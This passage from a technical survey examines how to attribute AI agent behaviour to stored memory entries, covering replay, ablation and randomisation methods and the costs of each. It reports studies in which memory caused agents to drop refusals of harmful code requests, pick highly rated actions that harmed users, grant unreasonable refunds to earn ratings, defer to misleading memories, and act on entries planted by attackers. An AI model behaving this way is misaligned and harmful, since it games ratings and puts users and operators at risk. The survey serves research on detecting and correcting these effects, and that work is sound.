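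The benchmark also requires exactly one primary cause for every trajectory. The researchers argue that an unordered set of causes would be more ambiguous and lead to less consistent labels. This requirement is reasonable for many planted attacks, which have one origin, but it works badly for notes A and B. The two notes are interchangeable, yet the label would have to name one of them, and a method that chose the other would be marked wrong. The chains don't solve this, because they contain secondary steps rather than equal causes.

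AgenTracer instead makes labels by replaying failed trajectories with changes and by inserting faults into trajectories. These labels are based on the observed effects of changes, so they are better evidence of causation than a reader's opinion. However, inserted faults have the same limits as planted text, and when components duplicate each other, the replays would have to remove them together.

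## Whether a stored memory entry changed what an agent did

An agent's memory software may keep hundreds of entries, most of which have nothing to do with the current task. An entry can be in any of five states, and it has to reach the last one to affect the result:

1. Stored: the entry is in the memory store.
2. Retrieved: the software selects it for the current step, usually because it resembles the request.
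3. Delivered: its text appears in the model's context, possibly shortened or as a preview.
4. Acted on: it shapes something the agent does, such as a search, an edit or a recommendation.
5. Consequential: that action changes the outcome of the task.

Good logs can settle the first three claims. The last two are causal, and a log can mislead about both. Leave-one-out, ContextCite and similar methods score only the text in the context, so they give no information about an entry that never entered it.

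### An action that matches an entry

*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) describes a coding agent that receives a memory entry stating that a function needs a delay between retries. The agent first sees the entry at step 6 and adds the delay at step 7, without mentioning the entry. Whether the entry led the agent to add the delay depends on what the agent did at step 4, before it saw the entry.

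| What the agent did at step 4 | Did it act on the entry? |
|---|---|
| Planned to add a delay | No, because the earlier plan explains the edit |
| Asked whether the retries need a delay | Unclear, because the question and the entry both came before the edit |
| Printed the function's code, which has no delay | Yes, because only the entry mentioned a delay |

The edit matches the entry equally well in all three cases, but in the first the agent didn't need the entry. An analyst therefore has to know what the agent was already going to do, as well as how closely its action matches the entry.

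### Judging deliveries from a recording

MemUse, the method Xu and colleagues introduce, makes this comparison for every entry in a recorded run. It reconstructs the exact input in which the agent first saw the entry, then removes the text that delivered the entry. The remaining text, the prior context, shows what else the agent could see at the time.

MemUse then gives each entry a credit window, the range of steps whose actions can be credited to it. The window opens when the agent first sees the entry and normally closes at the end of the run. If the software delivers the same entry again after the first copy has left the context, the new copy gets the credit. If the first copy is still visible and the second adds nothing, the first keeps the credit. Without this rule, one useful entry could be counted many times, because 88% of one tested system's deliveries were exact repeats.

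MemUse counts only actions within the window, but it tracks their consequences to the end of the run. For example, a test at step 30 can show that an edit at step 7 was a mistake.

The judge is a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. For each entry, it rates whether the entry was relevant, accurate, and new to the agent, whether the entry influenced an action, and whether that action helped or did harm. Software then checks that the judge has read enough of the recording. To rule that an entry had no influence, for example, the judge must have read every step in the credit window. To rule that an action helped, it must have read everything from the start of the window to the end of the run. If an answer fails these checks, the software returns it for revision. The checks show that the judge opened the evidence, but not that it interpreted the evidence correctly.

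### Results on 8,000 coding runs

Xu and colleagues applied MemUse to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs in Python projects. The agent worked through the bugs in a fixed order so that it could use memories from earlier tasks on later ones. They tested three memory systems, one of them in two configurations, and ran the benchmark four times with each of the four setups, for a total of 8,000 runs with memory. They used another 2,000 runs without memory as a baseline.

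| System | Change in tasks solved (points) | Relevant share of delivered entries | Relevant entries left unused | Entries acted on | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemGovern | +0.40 | 15.1% | 51.3% | 112 | 84 | 10 |
| Mem0, local and global | −0.25 | 1.4% | 79.7% | 121 | 86 | 2 |
| Mem0, local | −0.20 | 1.4% | 77.1% | 160 | 108 | 2 |
| TencentDB | −0.30 | 28.5% | 75.1% | 321 | 143 | 2 |

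Without memory, the agent solved 73.0% of the tasks. No memory system changed this by more than 0.4 percentage points, and every 95% interval for the change included zero. But TencentDB almost quadrupled the cost of a run.

The ratings suggest that memory made so little difference because most delivered entries were irrelevant and the agent left between 51% and 80% of the relevant ones unused. About half of the unused relevant entries in Mem0, and 90% of those in TencentDB, contained information the agent didn't already have. Of the entries the agent did act on, it first acted on 52% in a later step than the one in which it first saw them.

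The judge rated 421 of the 714 entries the agent acted on as helpful and 16 as harmful, and couldn't determine the effect of 213. An entry's accuracy didn't determine whether it helped. Ten entries contained false claims but still helped, for instance because testing a wrong fix revealed the real cause of the bug. Only 3 of the 16 harmful entries contradicted the evidence.

An entry helped in 383 runs, but 23.2% of those still failed, which is only slightly below the agent's 27% failure rate without memory. An entry did harm in 16 runs, 5 of which still succeeded. About two-thirds of the runs in which an entry helped were on tasks that the agent had solved in all four baseline runs. On those tasks, the entry may have made the work easier, but it could hardly have improved the success rate.

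### Why these verdicts are not causal effects

Xu and colleagues state that a verdict describes what happened in the recorded run, not what would have happened without the entry. In the third version of the retry example, the judge credits the entry even if a capable agent would have thought of the delay without it. To measure the entry's effect, an analyst would have to remove it and rerun the agent from step 6 many times. If the agent still added the delay in 18 of 20 reruns, the entry made little difference.

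MemUse can also miss real influence. It records none when it finds no trace, but an entry might make an agent more cautious without supplying any detail that later appears in an action. In 71 runs, the agent solved a task that it had failed in all four baseline runs, and the judge found a helpful entry in only 6 of those 71. Most of the other 65 successes were probably due to chance, but an entry could have influenced some of them without leaving a trace in the recordings.

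Duplicates are a problem here too, because MemUse can classify the same note differently depending on when it arrives, even if its eventual effect is the same. If the assistant from the chair example received notes A and B in the same delivery, MemUse would remove both when reconstructing the prior context, so both would count as new. If B arrived later, while A was still visible, B would count as redundant.

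The judge also had the correct fix for every bug. The rules let it use the fix to rate relevance and accuracy, but require evidence from the recording to rate influence and effect. It didn't have the test results for the agent's solution, so it couldn't call an entry helpful just because the run succeeded. Still, having the fix may make the judge more likely to interpret an entry as pointing towards it. The researchers didn't measure how often the judge agrees with people, which matters because language models have done badly at finding the faulty step in an agent's run.

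The comparison with the no-memory runs is an intervention, but it tests a whole memory system. To test single entries, an experiment has to control what each entry contains and when the agent sees it.

### Running the same task with and without an entry

In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) ran agents on the same web tasks with and without a short memory. Each pair of runs started with the website in the same state, and the models always chose the most likely next token, so differences within a pair should come from the memory. The comparison therefore measures the memory's total effect.

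The memory gave helpful advice, gave plausible but wrong advice, or concerned a different task on the same website. The last kind served as a control for adding any text at all. The researchers also varied when the agent could see the memory:

- early, at the first step only;
- persistent, at every step;
- late, from the third step onwards.

They tested five models on 77 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses realistic websites. Persistent wrong advice lowered every model's success rate, by up to 20.8 percentage points. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest drop, and persistent wrong advice harmed it significantly more than wrong advice given only at the first step. Late advice had little effect, perhaps because half the runs lasted only about seven steps. The control memory changed success rates by no more than 3 points.

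A language model judged whether each agent's first action followed the wrong advice. The table compares success on the tasks where it did.

| Model | Followed the advice | Success without memory | Success with wrong advice | Loss in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% | 2.1 (−10.6 to 14.9) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% | 7.1 (−4.8 to 19.1) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% | 9.4 (−3.8 to 22.6) |
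| Gemini-3-Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% | 18.5 (3.7 to 33.3) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% | 25.5 (11.8 to 39.2) |

The models followed the advice about equally often, but following it hurt the stronger models more. Chen and colleagues call this the compliance trap. The choice of tasks may explain some of this pattern. They picked the 77 tasks because memory had changed the result for one of the two Qwen models, which could exaggerate the losses for Qwen in particular.

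They therefore built a second benchmark, MemTrapBench, with 231 longer tasks that each contain a tempting wrong path. Persistent wrong advice lowered the success rates of the four models tested by 9.5 to 26.0 percentage points, while the control memory changed them by at most 2.6. Helpful advice raised them by 25 to 31 points. The stronger models again lost more points, mostly because their success rates were higher to begin with. Wrong advice eliminated 79% to 94% of each model's original success rate.

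These agents followed wrong advice about two-thirds of the time, whereas the coding agent acted on at most 4% of the entries in an average delivery. The two results are compatible because the researchers wrote the WebArena memories by hand, as lists of dos and don'ts that name real buttons and links on the site, while most of the coding agent's entries were irrelevant. When Chen and colleagues used automatically generated memories on 684 WebArena tasks, success changed by between −2.3 and +1.7 points, which is much closer to the coding result.

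### Replacing an entry instead of deleting it

Even a paired run doesn't show whether an agent acted differently because it lost an entry's information or because removing the entry disturbed it in some other way. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) address this problem in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, using robots whose memory is a numerical record of what they have observed.

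In one task, a robot picks up a block from one of several trays and must later return it to the same tray. By then the trays look the same, so only the robot's memory shows where the block came from. The researchers gave the robot's control system memories of two different pasts and kept everything else identical. The robot's movements changed in all 64 pairs of memories, but it chose the right tray only 73% of the time. It chose correctly for both pasts in every repetition for only 20 of the pairs. In a second, block-swapping task, the movements changed in all 24 pairs but the choice of tray never did.

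A change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an agent used the memory's content. Similarly, removing a note might change the wording of an assistant's recommendation but not which chair it recommends.

The stronger test replaces the memory in the middle of a run. Zhang and colleagues compared three interventions:

- Restoring the robot's own memory barely affected success. One control system succeeded in 48 of 48 runs and the other in 47, so the replacement procedure itself did little harm.
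- Inserting a memory of the opposite past sent the robot to the wrong tray in all 48 runs for each system.
- Clearing the memory disrupted the robot without directing it to a particular tray.

In a separate group of runs with one of the systems, the researchers recorded which tray the robot first headed for. It headed for the tray in the inserted memory more often when they replaced the original memory than when they cleared it, by 58 percentage points if they intervened early and 67 if they intervened late. These differences would be near zero if any disturbance had the same effect, so the robot was following the content of the memory.

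An operator could run the same test on the chair recommendation by replacing note A with a note of similar length in which the user regretted the expensive purchase. If this made the recommendation much less likely than deleting A did, the assistant must be using the note's content. The test could work even with note B in place, because the new note contradicts B, whereas deleting A leaves B to support the same recommendation. But the test measures the effect of the new note, so it doesn't show how much the original mattered.

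Clearing the memory isn't a perfect baseline either. The robot's memory filled up again with new observations after the researchers cleared it. An agent that writes notes as it works could also recreate an entry that an analyst has deleted.

### What retrieval logs leave undetermined

Because reruns take a lot of compute, an alternative is to estimate an entry's value from ordinary logs, which record the entries retrieved for each task and whether the agent succeeded. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) proves that this method can fail, however long the log is, when the software retrieves the k most relevant entries for every request (top-k retrieval).

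The example below uses invented numbers. It assumes that the software always retrieves two of four entries, W, X, Y and Z, and that each entry adds a fixed amount to the agent's chance of success.

| | Success with no entries | W adds | X adds | Y adds | Z adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Second explanation | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Third explanation | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

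All three explanations predict the same success rate for every pair, such as 0.6 for W and X and 0.2 for Y and Z. Entries Y and Z could be useless, useful or harmful, and no number of additional tasks with two entries each would show which. If each task has k entries, adding an amount s to every entry's value and subtracting k × s from the starting rate leaves every prediction unchanged.

The log does determine the differences between the four values. An operator who must delete one entry could see that Y and Z are the weakest, but not whether deleting either would help. Retrieving W alone often enough would distinguish between the three explanations, because they predict success rates of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.55.

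The log also can't separate the values of duplicates. If a search always retrieves notes A and B together, the log can determine at most their combined value. Behnam also considers benchmarks that ask each question only once and give it its own entries, so each question can determine at most one value. Across 14 memory benchmarks in 55 configurations, the logs didn't determine the value of any entry.

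Varying the number of entries retrieved isn't always enough to determine their value. On a shared store built from HotpotQA, retrieving three, five or eight entries from a fixed ranking determined the value of only 0.1% of entries, because each smaller set was part of the larger ones. Behnam's method, LEDGER, also fills about 40% of each retrieval with the relevant entries retrieved least often, which raised the share to 79.7%. The method lowered answer accuracy by 2.6 points on HotpotQA but raised it by 2.7 on LoCoMo, where ordinary retrieval had missed most of the evidence.

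Even a determined value may not be a causal effect. LEDGER chooses among entries similar to the request, so an entry about a difficult subject will appear mostly with difficult questions and may therefore look harmful. The guarantee for its confidence intervals assumes there are no such patterns, and the researcher tested the intervals on artificial logs that satisfied this assumption.

### Values from a smaller model

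Another method avoids relying on the log by testing combinations of memory entries that the agent never retrieved. *MemLens* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides past conversations into small units and has a proxy model, by default Qwen2.5-7B, answer questions with different subsets of them. A language model scores the answers. The software uses these scores to estimate each unit's Shapley value, then keeps the units whose values are above a threshold.

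These values are for the proxy, whereas MeClear scores the agent's own answers. If the proxy fails to use a complicated note that would help the agent, the note falls below the threshold and the system deletes it from the agent's memory. Wei and colleagues tested the system on simulated conversations with a student but don't report how well the proxy's values match those for a larger model.

### Choosing entries at random

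Confounding of the kind that affects LEDGER disappears if chance decides which entries the agent sees. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, use randomisation mainly to study entries that the software never retrieves. They write the value of an entry for a request as a product:

value = chance of retrieval × effect when retrieved

If an entry has no chance of being retrieved, deleting it changes nothing, so its value is zero however useful its contents are. That value is correct for an operator who wants to know what deleting the entry would do today, but it is misleading for someone deciding what to keep, because a better search might find the entry later. Randomly deleting entries from the store doesn't solve this problem, and in the researchers' experiments 52% of such deletions left the retrieved context unchanged.

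The method reserves a few places in the context for entries chosen at random from a pool. It fills them so that every entry appears about equally often and with a known probability. With 90 requests, two reserved places and 32 entries, each entry appears five or six times. If the entries were drawn independently instead, about a third would appear fewer than five times. The method then estimates an entry's effect by comparing the average result with and without it.

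Ordinary retrieval left the value undetermined for 54% of the entries needed to answer questions in LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, and for 67% in LoCoMo. With random exposure, the estimates separated needed entries from the rest with a score of 0.66, compared with 0.54 without random exposure. Guessing would score 0.5.

A score of 0.66 is still weak, probably in part because of sampling error. If the agent succeeds about half the time, its success rate over five or six appearances has a standard error of about 0.21, so only very large effects would stand out. Random exposure also adds irrelevant entries to real users' requests, and it would be unwise to include any that might contain a planted instruction. An operator could avoid both problems by replaying old requests offline.

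More data wouldn't fully solve the problem, because an entry's usefulness depends on the request. A note about a user's allergy, for example, may be essential for one request after being useless for a hundred others. When Behnam and Wang estimated values separately for each question, the score rose to 0.78 on the same question, but no way of averaging the values over past questions predicted which entries would help with new ones.

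## Finding the entries behind an agent's changed priorities

Suppose the assistant used to advise against most expensive purchases but now often recommends them, and its operator wants to know which memory entries are responsible. This is a priority shift, a lasting change in how an agent weighs one aim (here, saving money) against another (buying good equipment) across similar decisions. The operator has to explain a pattern of choices, because a single recommendation can't establish a shift. The assistant in the three-note example recommends the chair about one time in eight even with no notes.

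Attributing one long response is also a poor way to explain the choice it contains. Suppose the assistant writes that the chair is worth buying and adds that the user's laptop paid for itself. Deleting the entry about the laptop might lower the log-probability of this response by 30 because the model would have no record of the laptop to mention. But the assistant might still recommend the chair without that entry, in which case the entry would get a high score for supplying the wording even though it had no effect on the choice.

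### Scoring the choice instead of the response

A contrastive score removes most of the wording by comparing two options. For a decision q and a memory M, it is

c(q, M) = log p(spend | q, M) − log p(save | q, M)

This is the log-odds of spending over saving. If these are the only two options, it equals the logit used for the chair. To measure priorities, the analyst fixes a set of n decisions and averages their scores:

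S(M) = [c(q1, M) + … + c(qn, M)] / n

The shift between an earlier memory M0 and the current memory M1 is S(M1) − S(M0). The table gives an invented example with four decisions.

| Purchase | Log-odds with earlier memory | Log-odds with current memory |
|---|---|---|
| Office chair | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Monitor | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Holiday | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Handbag | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Average | −2.25 | −0.75 |

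The assistant became much more willing to recommend work equipment but no more willing to recommend anything else, so no single decision shifted by the average of 1.5. An average could also hide changes in opposite directions, so the analyst should report the separate scores as well.

The analyst can obtain the probabilities by writing the start of the response so that the next token is the choice. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* to study what happens inside a model as it makes the choice. They fill in a tool call up to the value of an important setting, such as whether to run a quick or a comprehensive check.

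This shortcut skips any reasoning the agent would have done before choosing, and a memory may influence the choice through that reasoning. If the agent reasons first, letting each run finish and counting the choices is safer. Adding 0.5 to each option's count keeps the log-odds finite when every run chooses the same option.

### The assistant that stopped being frugal

The chair example resembles a case that Qian and colleagues constructed. A family financial assistant starts with a strong preference for frugality and is supposed to discourage expensive purchases. When the user considers an expensive gaming laptop, the assistant suggests cheaper alternatives. The user buys the laptop anyway and reports a month later that it has saved money and brought in extra income. The user then asks about a $1,000 ergonomic chair. The assistant retrieves the laptop story from memory, reconsiders its view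 of spending and recommends the chair.

Temporal gain ranked the user's report about the laptop above every other component. The highest-ranked sentence in the report was the user's statement that the laptop's performance "helped me earn $800", followed by a remark that buying good tools can save money. The assistant's response to the report also scored highly. Qian and colleagues call the change value drift, and conclude that the assistant over-generalised from one success without properly distinguishing a chair from a laptop.

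Attribution can be useful even when nothing has visibly failed. In this case, the assistant answered the question and no tool returned an error, so software that looks for failed steps would have found nothing. The trace also gives the operator a specific passage to test.

But the case contains only one decision after the report, so it can't show that the assistant's priorities changed. The assistant might have recommended the chair and still rejected an expensive holiday. The method also scores the recommendation the assistant wrote and doesn't sample new decisions without the report. Even without the report, a model told to be frugal might consider a good chair a sensible purchase for someone who works at a desk. The researchers also built the case around one vivid success that contradicts the instructions, while a real memory store could hold dozens of weaker reasons to spend.

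### Evidence that memory changes what agents favour

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report larger changes, though most of them test the memory as a whole rather than individual entries. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work on software bugs for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The researchers didn't test which strategies were responsible, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the strategies' advice from the effect of adding any text about coding.

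In another experiment, they gave seven models invented records of past actions and their ratings. In one of the 40 cases, a medical agent with such a record told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had earned high ratings but harmed the user or the business. They never did so without the records. Telling the models to treat memories as references instead of rules lowered the average rate of such choices from 71.8% to 51.4%.

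Shao and colleagues also followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed suddenly at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then came to associate refunds with good ratings. This is a plausible cause, but they didn't test it by removing the record of that refund and rerunning the agent. They also measured behaviour on only ten test questions every ten rounds, so some of the apparent suddenness could be chance.

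*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a different trade-off, between agreeing with a user's past views and following the evidence. In a preliminary test, the researchers added one misleading memory to each of a set of factual questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the rate at which it followed the misleading memory rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. This tests individual memories, but the researchers wrote each one for its question, so the result doesn't show a lasting change across decisions.

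The main benchmark compared seven memory systems with no memory and with the full record of past conversations. On factual questions, every system made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less accurate than it was with no memory. When a user's preference had changed, Qwen3-8B answered correctly 53% of the time if Mem0, one of the systems, retrieved only the new preference, and 26% if it retrieved both the old and the new. The old preference probably misled the model, but the two sets of questions may also have differed in difficulty. Rerunning the second set with the old preference removed from the retrieved text would have settled this.

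Dabas and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of a trait spreading from one kind of decision to another. They wrote 105 professional tasks in which an agent must choose a tool's settings, and gave it five or six memories about the user's private life. For example, when a user who skims novels needs to merge a large product catalogue, the agent chooses a quick check instead of a comprehensive one. The researchers ran each task five times with no memories, with neutral memories and with biased memories, which all reflected one trait, such as impatience or thrift. Across eight models, the share of important settings that changed for the worse was 5% to 12% with neutral memories and 38% to 83% with biased ones.

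These rates represent a worst case because the researchers refined each task over four attempts to make the effect as large as possible. When they paired the memories with different tasks, which removed shared vocabulary, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. The researchers changed whole sets of memories and didn't measure the effect of deleting any one entry.

Two studies do test stored entries one at a time, but the harmful entries came from attackers. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes an entry from the store, reruns the search and the agent's response, and records how much less harmful the response becomes. It adds up these scores over many harmful responses, which comes close to explaining a pattern of behavior. It then ranks entries by combining this total with a measure of how much each entry contradicts similar ones, deletes the top-ranked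 entries and repeats the same tasks. For GPT-4o, an older model, this reduced the attack's success rate on a question-answering task from 70% to 0%. After deleting the same number of entries at random, the rate was 74%.

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rewrites one retrieved memory to remove the suspected instruction, then replays the agent from the same point with the original and the rewritten version. It does this three times and takes the majority result. The paper's tests also show that reading the entries is not enough. When Claude Opus 5 tried to identify the memories whose rewriting changed the agent's behaviour or the outcome on one benchmark, its average precision was 0.13, compared with 0.04 for guessing. A small model trained on the replay results reached 0.24, which is still far from reliable.

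### A procedure for tracing a shift

The following procedure is a proposal. It combines parts of these experiments with the ablation methods used for single responses.

1. Write about 40 decisions that involve the same trade-off, before reading the memory entries. Use half for the search and set the rest aside. In both halves, include some decisions that the suspected kind of memory shouldn't affect.
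2. Run the search half with the current memory and with an earlier copy, or with an empty memory if no copy exists. Keep the model, instructions and tools the same.
3. Check that the shift disappears when the agent has no memory. If it remains, the model's weights, the prompt or the tools may be responsible. Add neutral entries as a further control, in case any memory at all has the same effect.
4. Delete groups of entries, then single entries from the groups that matter.
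5. After each deletion, regenerate everything that follows, including the memory search, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls. Use simulated tools so that no purchase or refund happens twice.
6. Restore the suspected entries to a clean copy of the memory and check that the shift returns.
7. Repeat the deletion and the restoration on the decisions set aside in step 1.

Restoring entries reveals causes that single deletions miss, such as the duplicate notes A and B. Restoring either note to an assistant with no notes brings back the shift in priorities.

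Step 7 guards against a selection effect. If an analyst tests 64 entries and picks the one with the largest measured effect, chance probably inflated that measurement. Measuring the entry's effect again on new decisions gives a fairer estimate.

Sometimes the provider updates the model while the memory is growing. If the old model is still available, the analyst can run all four combinations of old and new model with old and new memory. If the shift appears only when the new model and new memory are combined, neither is the sole cause.

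### What it costs

With 20 decisions, 64 ablations per decision and 10 samples per ablation, the search takes 12,800 runs. If an average run involves 15 calls to the model, that is 192,000 calls.

Even then, the result for any one decision is imprecise. A rate estimated from 10 samples has a standard error of up to 0.16. Averaging over 20 decisions reduces this to about 0.035, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of up to 0.05. So an entry would have to change the spending rate by about 10 percentage points to be distinguishable from sampling noise.

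Searching by groups takes fewer runs. Suppose the store has 64 entries in eight groups of eight. The analyst runs the agent with the full memory, with an empty memory, with each group deleted, and then with each entry in the two most influential groups deleted. That makes 26 conditions, or 5,200 runs at 200 per condition. Adding each group to the clean copy takes another 1,600 runs and helps to catch duplicates in different groups.

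Alternatively, each of the 64 ablations could delete a random half of the store, as in ContextCite. All 12,800 runs would then contribute to the estimate for every entry, instead of 200 runs for each deletion. As with any ContextCite weights, the analyst would still have to test the top-weighted entries in the full store.

If the model gives log-probabilities and chooses without reasoning first, one scored run can replace each set of 10 samples. The search then takes 1,280 runs and has no sampling error.

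### Which parts have been tried

These five studies support individual steps, but none runs the whole sequence or uses ablation to trace a measured shift to entries that built up through ordinary use.

| Step | Closest published test | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Compare memories over fixed decisions | Dabas and colleagues, with neutral memories as a control | Memories from real users |
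| Delete groups of entries | Dabas and colleagues vary the share of biased entries | Finding an unknown group in a large store |
| Change one entry and rerun | Tan and colleagues; Pan and colleagues | Entries that no attacker planted |
| Restore suspected entries | Xiang and colleagues add one known memory per question | Entries found by ablation |
| Use new decisions | Dabas and colleagues pair memories with different tasks | Whether deleting the suspects removes the shift there |

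### Cases that strain the procedure

A shift may come from many weak entries. Suppose 60 entries each add 0.05 to the logit of spending and together raise it from −2 to 1. Deleting one lowers the spending rate from 73.1% to 72.1%. The analyst would need about 15,000 samples per condition to shrink the 95% margin of error to the size of that effect. The effect of deleting a random half of the entries is much easier to detect, because the rate falls to about 38%. The correct finding in this case is that the memory as a whole favours spending, since no single entry accounts for the shift.

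Duplicates have the opposite pattern, since any one of a few entries is enough on its own. An analyst can group paraphrases by meaning, but entries with different meanings can also substitute for each other. In the experiments by Dabas and colleagues, one memory describes a user who eats so fast that waiters ask whether something was wrong with the food. An entry about someone who never reads manuals would show the same impatience, but software that compares the texts might not group the two.

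The same researchers varied the share of biased entries in 21 tasks about impatience. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of settings that changed for the worse rose from 7% with no biased entries to 88% when a quarter were biased, and was 89% when all were. A quarter of five or six entries is only one or two, so if all of them were biased, deleting any one would probably change almost nothing. GPT-5.4 responded more gradually, reaching 31% when all the entries were biased (though the paper's main results give 48% for what appears to be the same condition). So entries in the same store could be redundant for one model, while for another each contributes a small part of the effect. Adding entries one at a time to a neutral memory would distinguish the two cases.

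Summaries create a problem that ablation can't fully solve. Memory software often condenses old conversations and may delete the originals. A record that an expensive laptop was worth the money for work might become "prefers quality over price". Dabas and colleagues found that memory systems frequently stored a preference as a general rule, without its personal context. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can also change the strength of a preference.

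Deleting the summary shows whether it affects the agent's decisions, but not which conversation caused the change in priorities. If the original conversations are still available, the analyst can leave one out, rebuild the summary several times and rerun the decisions. If they aren't, the analyst can still add a qualification to the summary, such as "for work equipment", and see whether the change shrinks. This identifies the wording that matters, but not the conversation it came from.

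*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes measuring the distance between numerical representations of an agent's current memory and a trusted reference record. An operator would have to keep such a record from the start. A large distance would show that the memory had changed, but the operator would still have to rerun the agent's decisions to find out whether the change affected them.

Some entries also influence the agent by changing what it retrieves or stores next. If the software retrieves a fixed number of entries, deleting the laptop story makes room for another, perhaps one about a cheap chair that broke. The assistant may then recommend expensive furniture as often as before, even though the laptop story influenced its original choice. To separate an entry's direct influence from its effect on retrieval, the analyst can run two tests. In one, the analyst deletes the entry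 from the store and repeats the search. In the other, the analyst deletes it only from the context and keeps the other retrieved entries fixed.

Over time, one entry can lead to others like it. The customer-service agent's first rewarded refund may have led to more refunds, each adding another record of a high rating. By round 100, deleting the first record might change nothing. The analyst could delete the first record and all the later refund records together, much as *MemPoison* (2026) treats every record derived from one malicious entry as a single unit. A better test of the original event would restore the agent to round 50, change the rating of that refund and rerun the remaining rounds.

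Finally, the shift may be a proper response to new facts. If the user has developed back pain, an assistant should become more willing to recommend a good chair. The procedure would find the back pain entry just as it would find a misleading one, because it measures influence and not whether the influence was justified. General warnings about memory have the same limitation. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate, its accuracy with full conversation records rose by 31.6 points on questions where memory conflicted with evidence. But on tasks that called for personal preferences, accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points, depending on the memory setup.

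Decisions that the memory shouldn't affect can help show whether the assistant has over-generalised. If a memory of a profitable laptop makes the assistant more willing to recommend monitors and office chairs, the assistant may have learned something reasonable about work equipment. If it also starts recommending expensive handbags, it has probably over-generalised. The operator still has to decide how far the original instruction to be frugal should apply. To keep a true record but limit its influence, the operator could rewrite the entry to state when it applies, then run the same decisions again.
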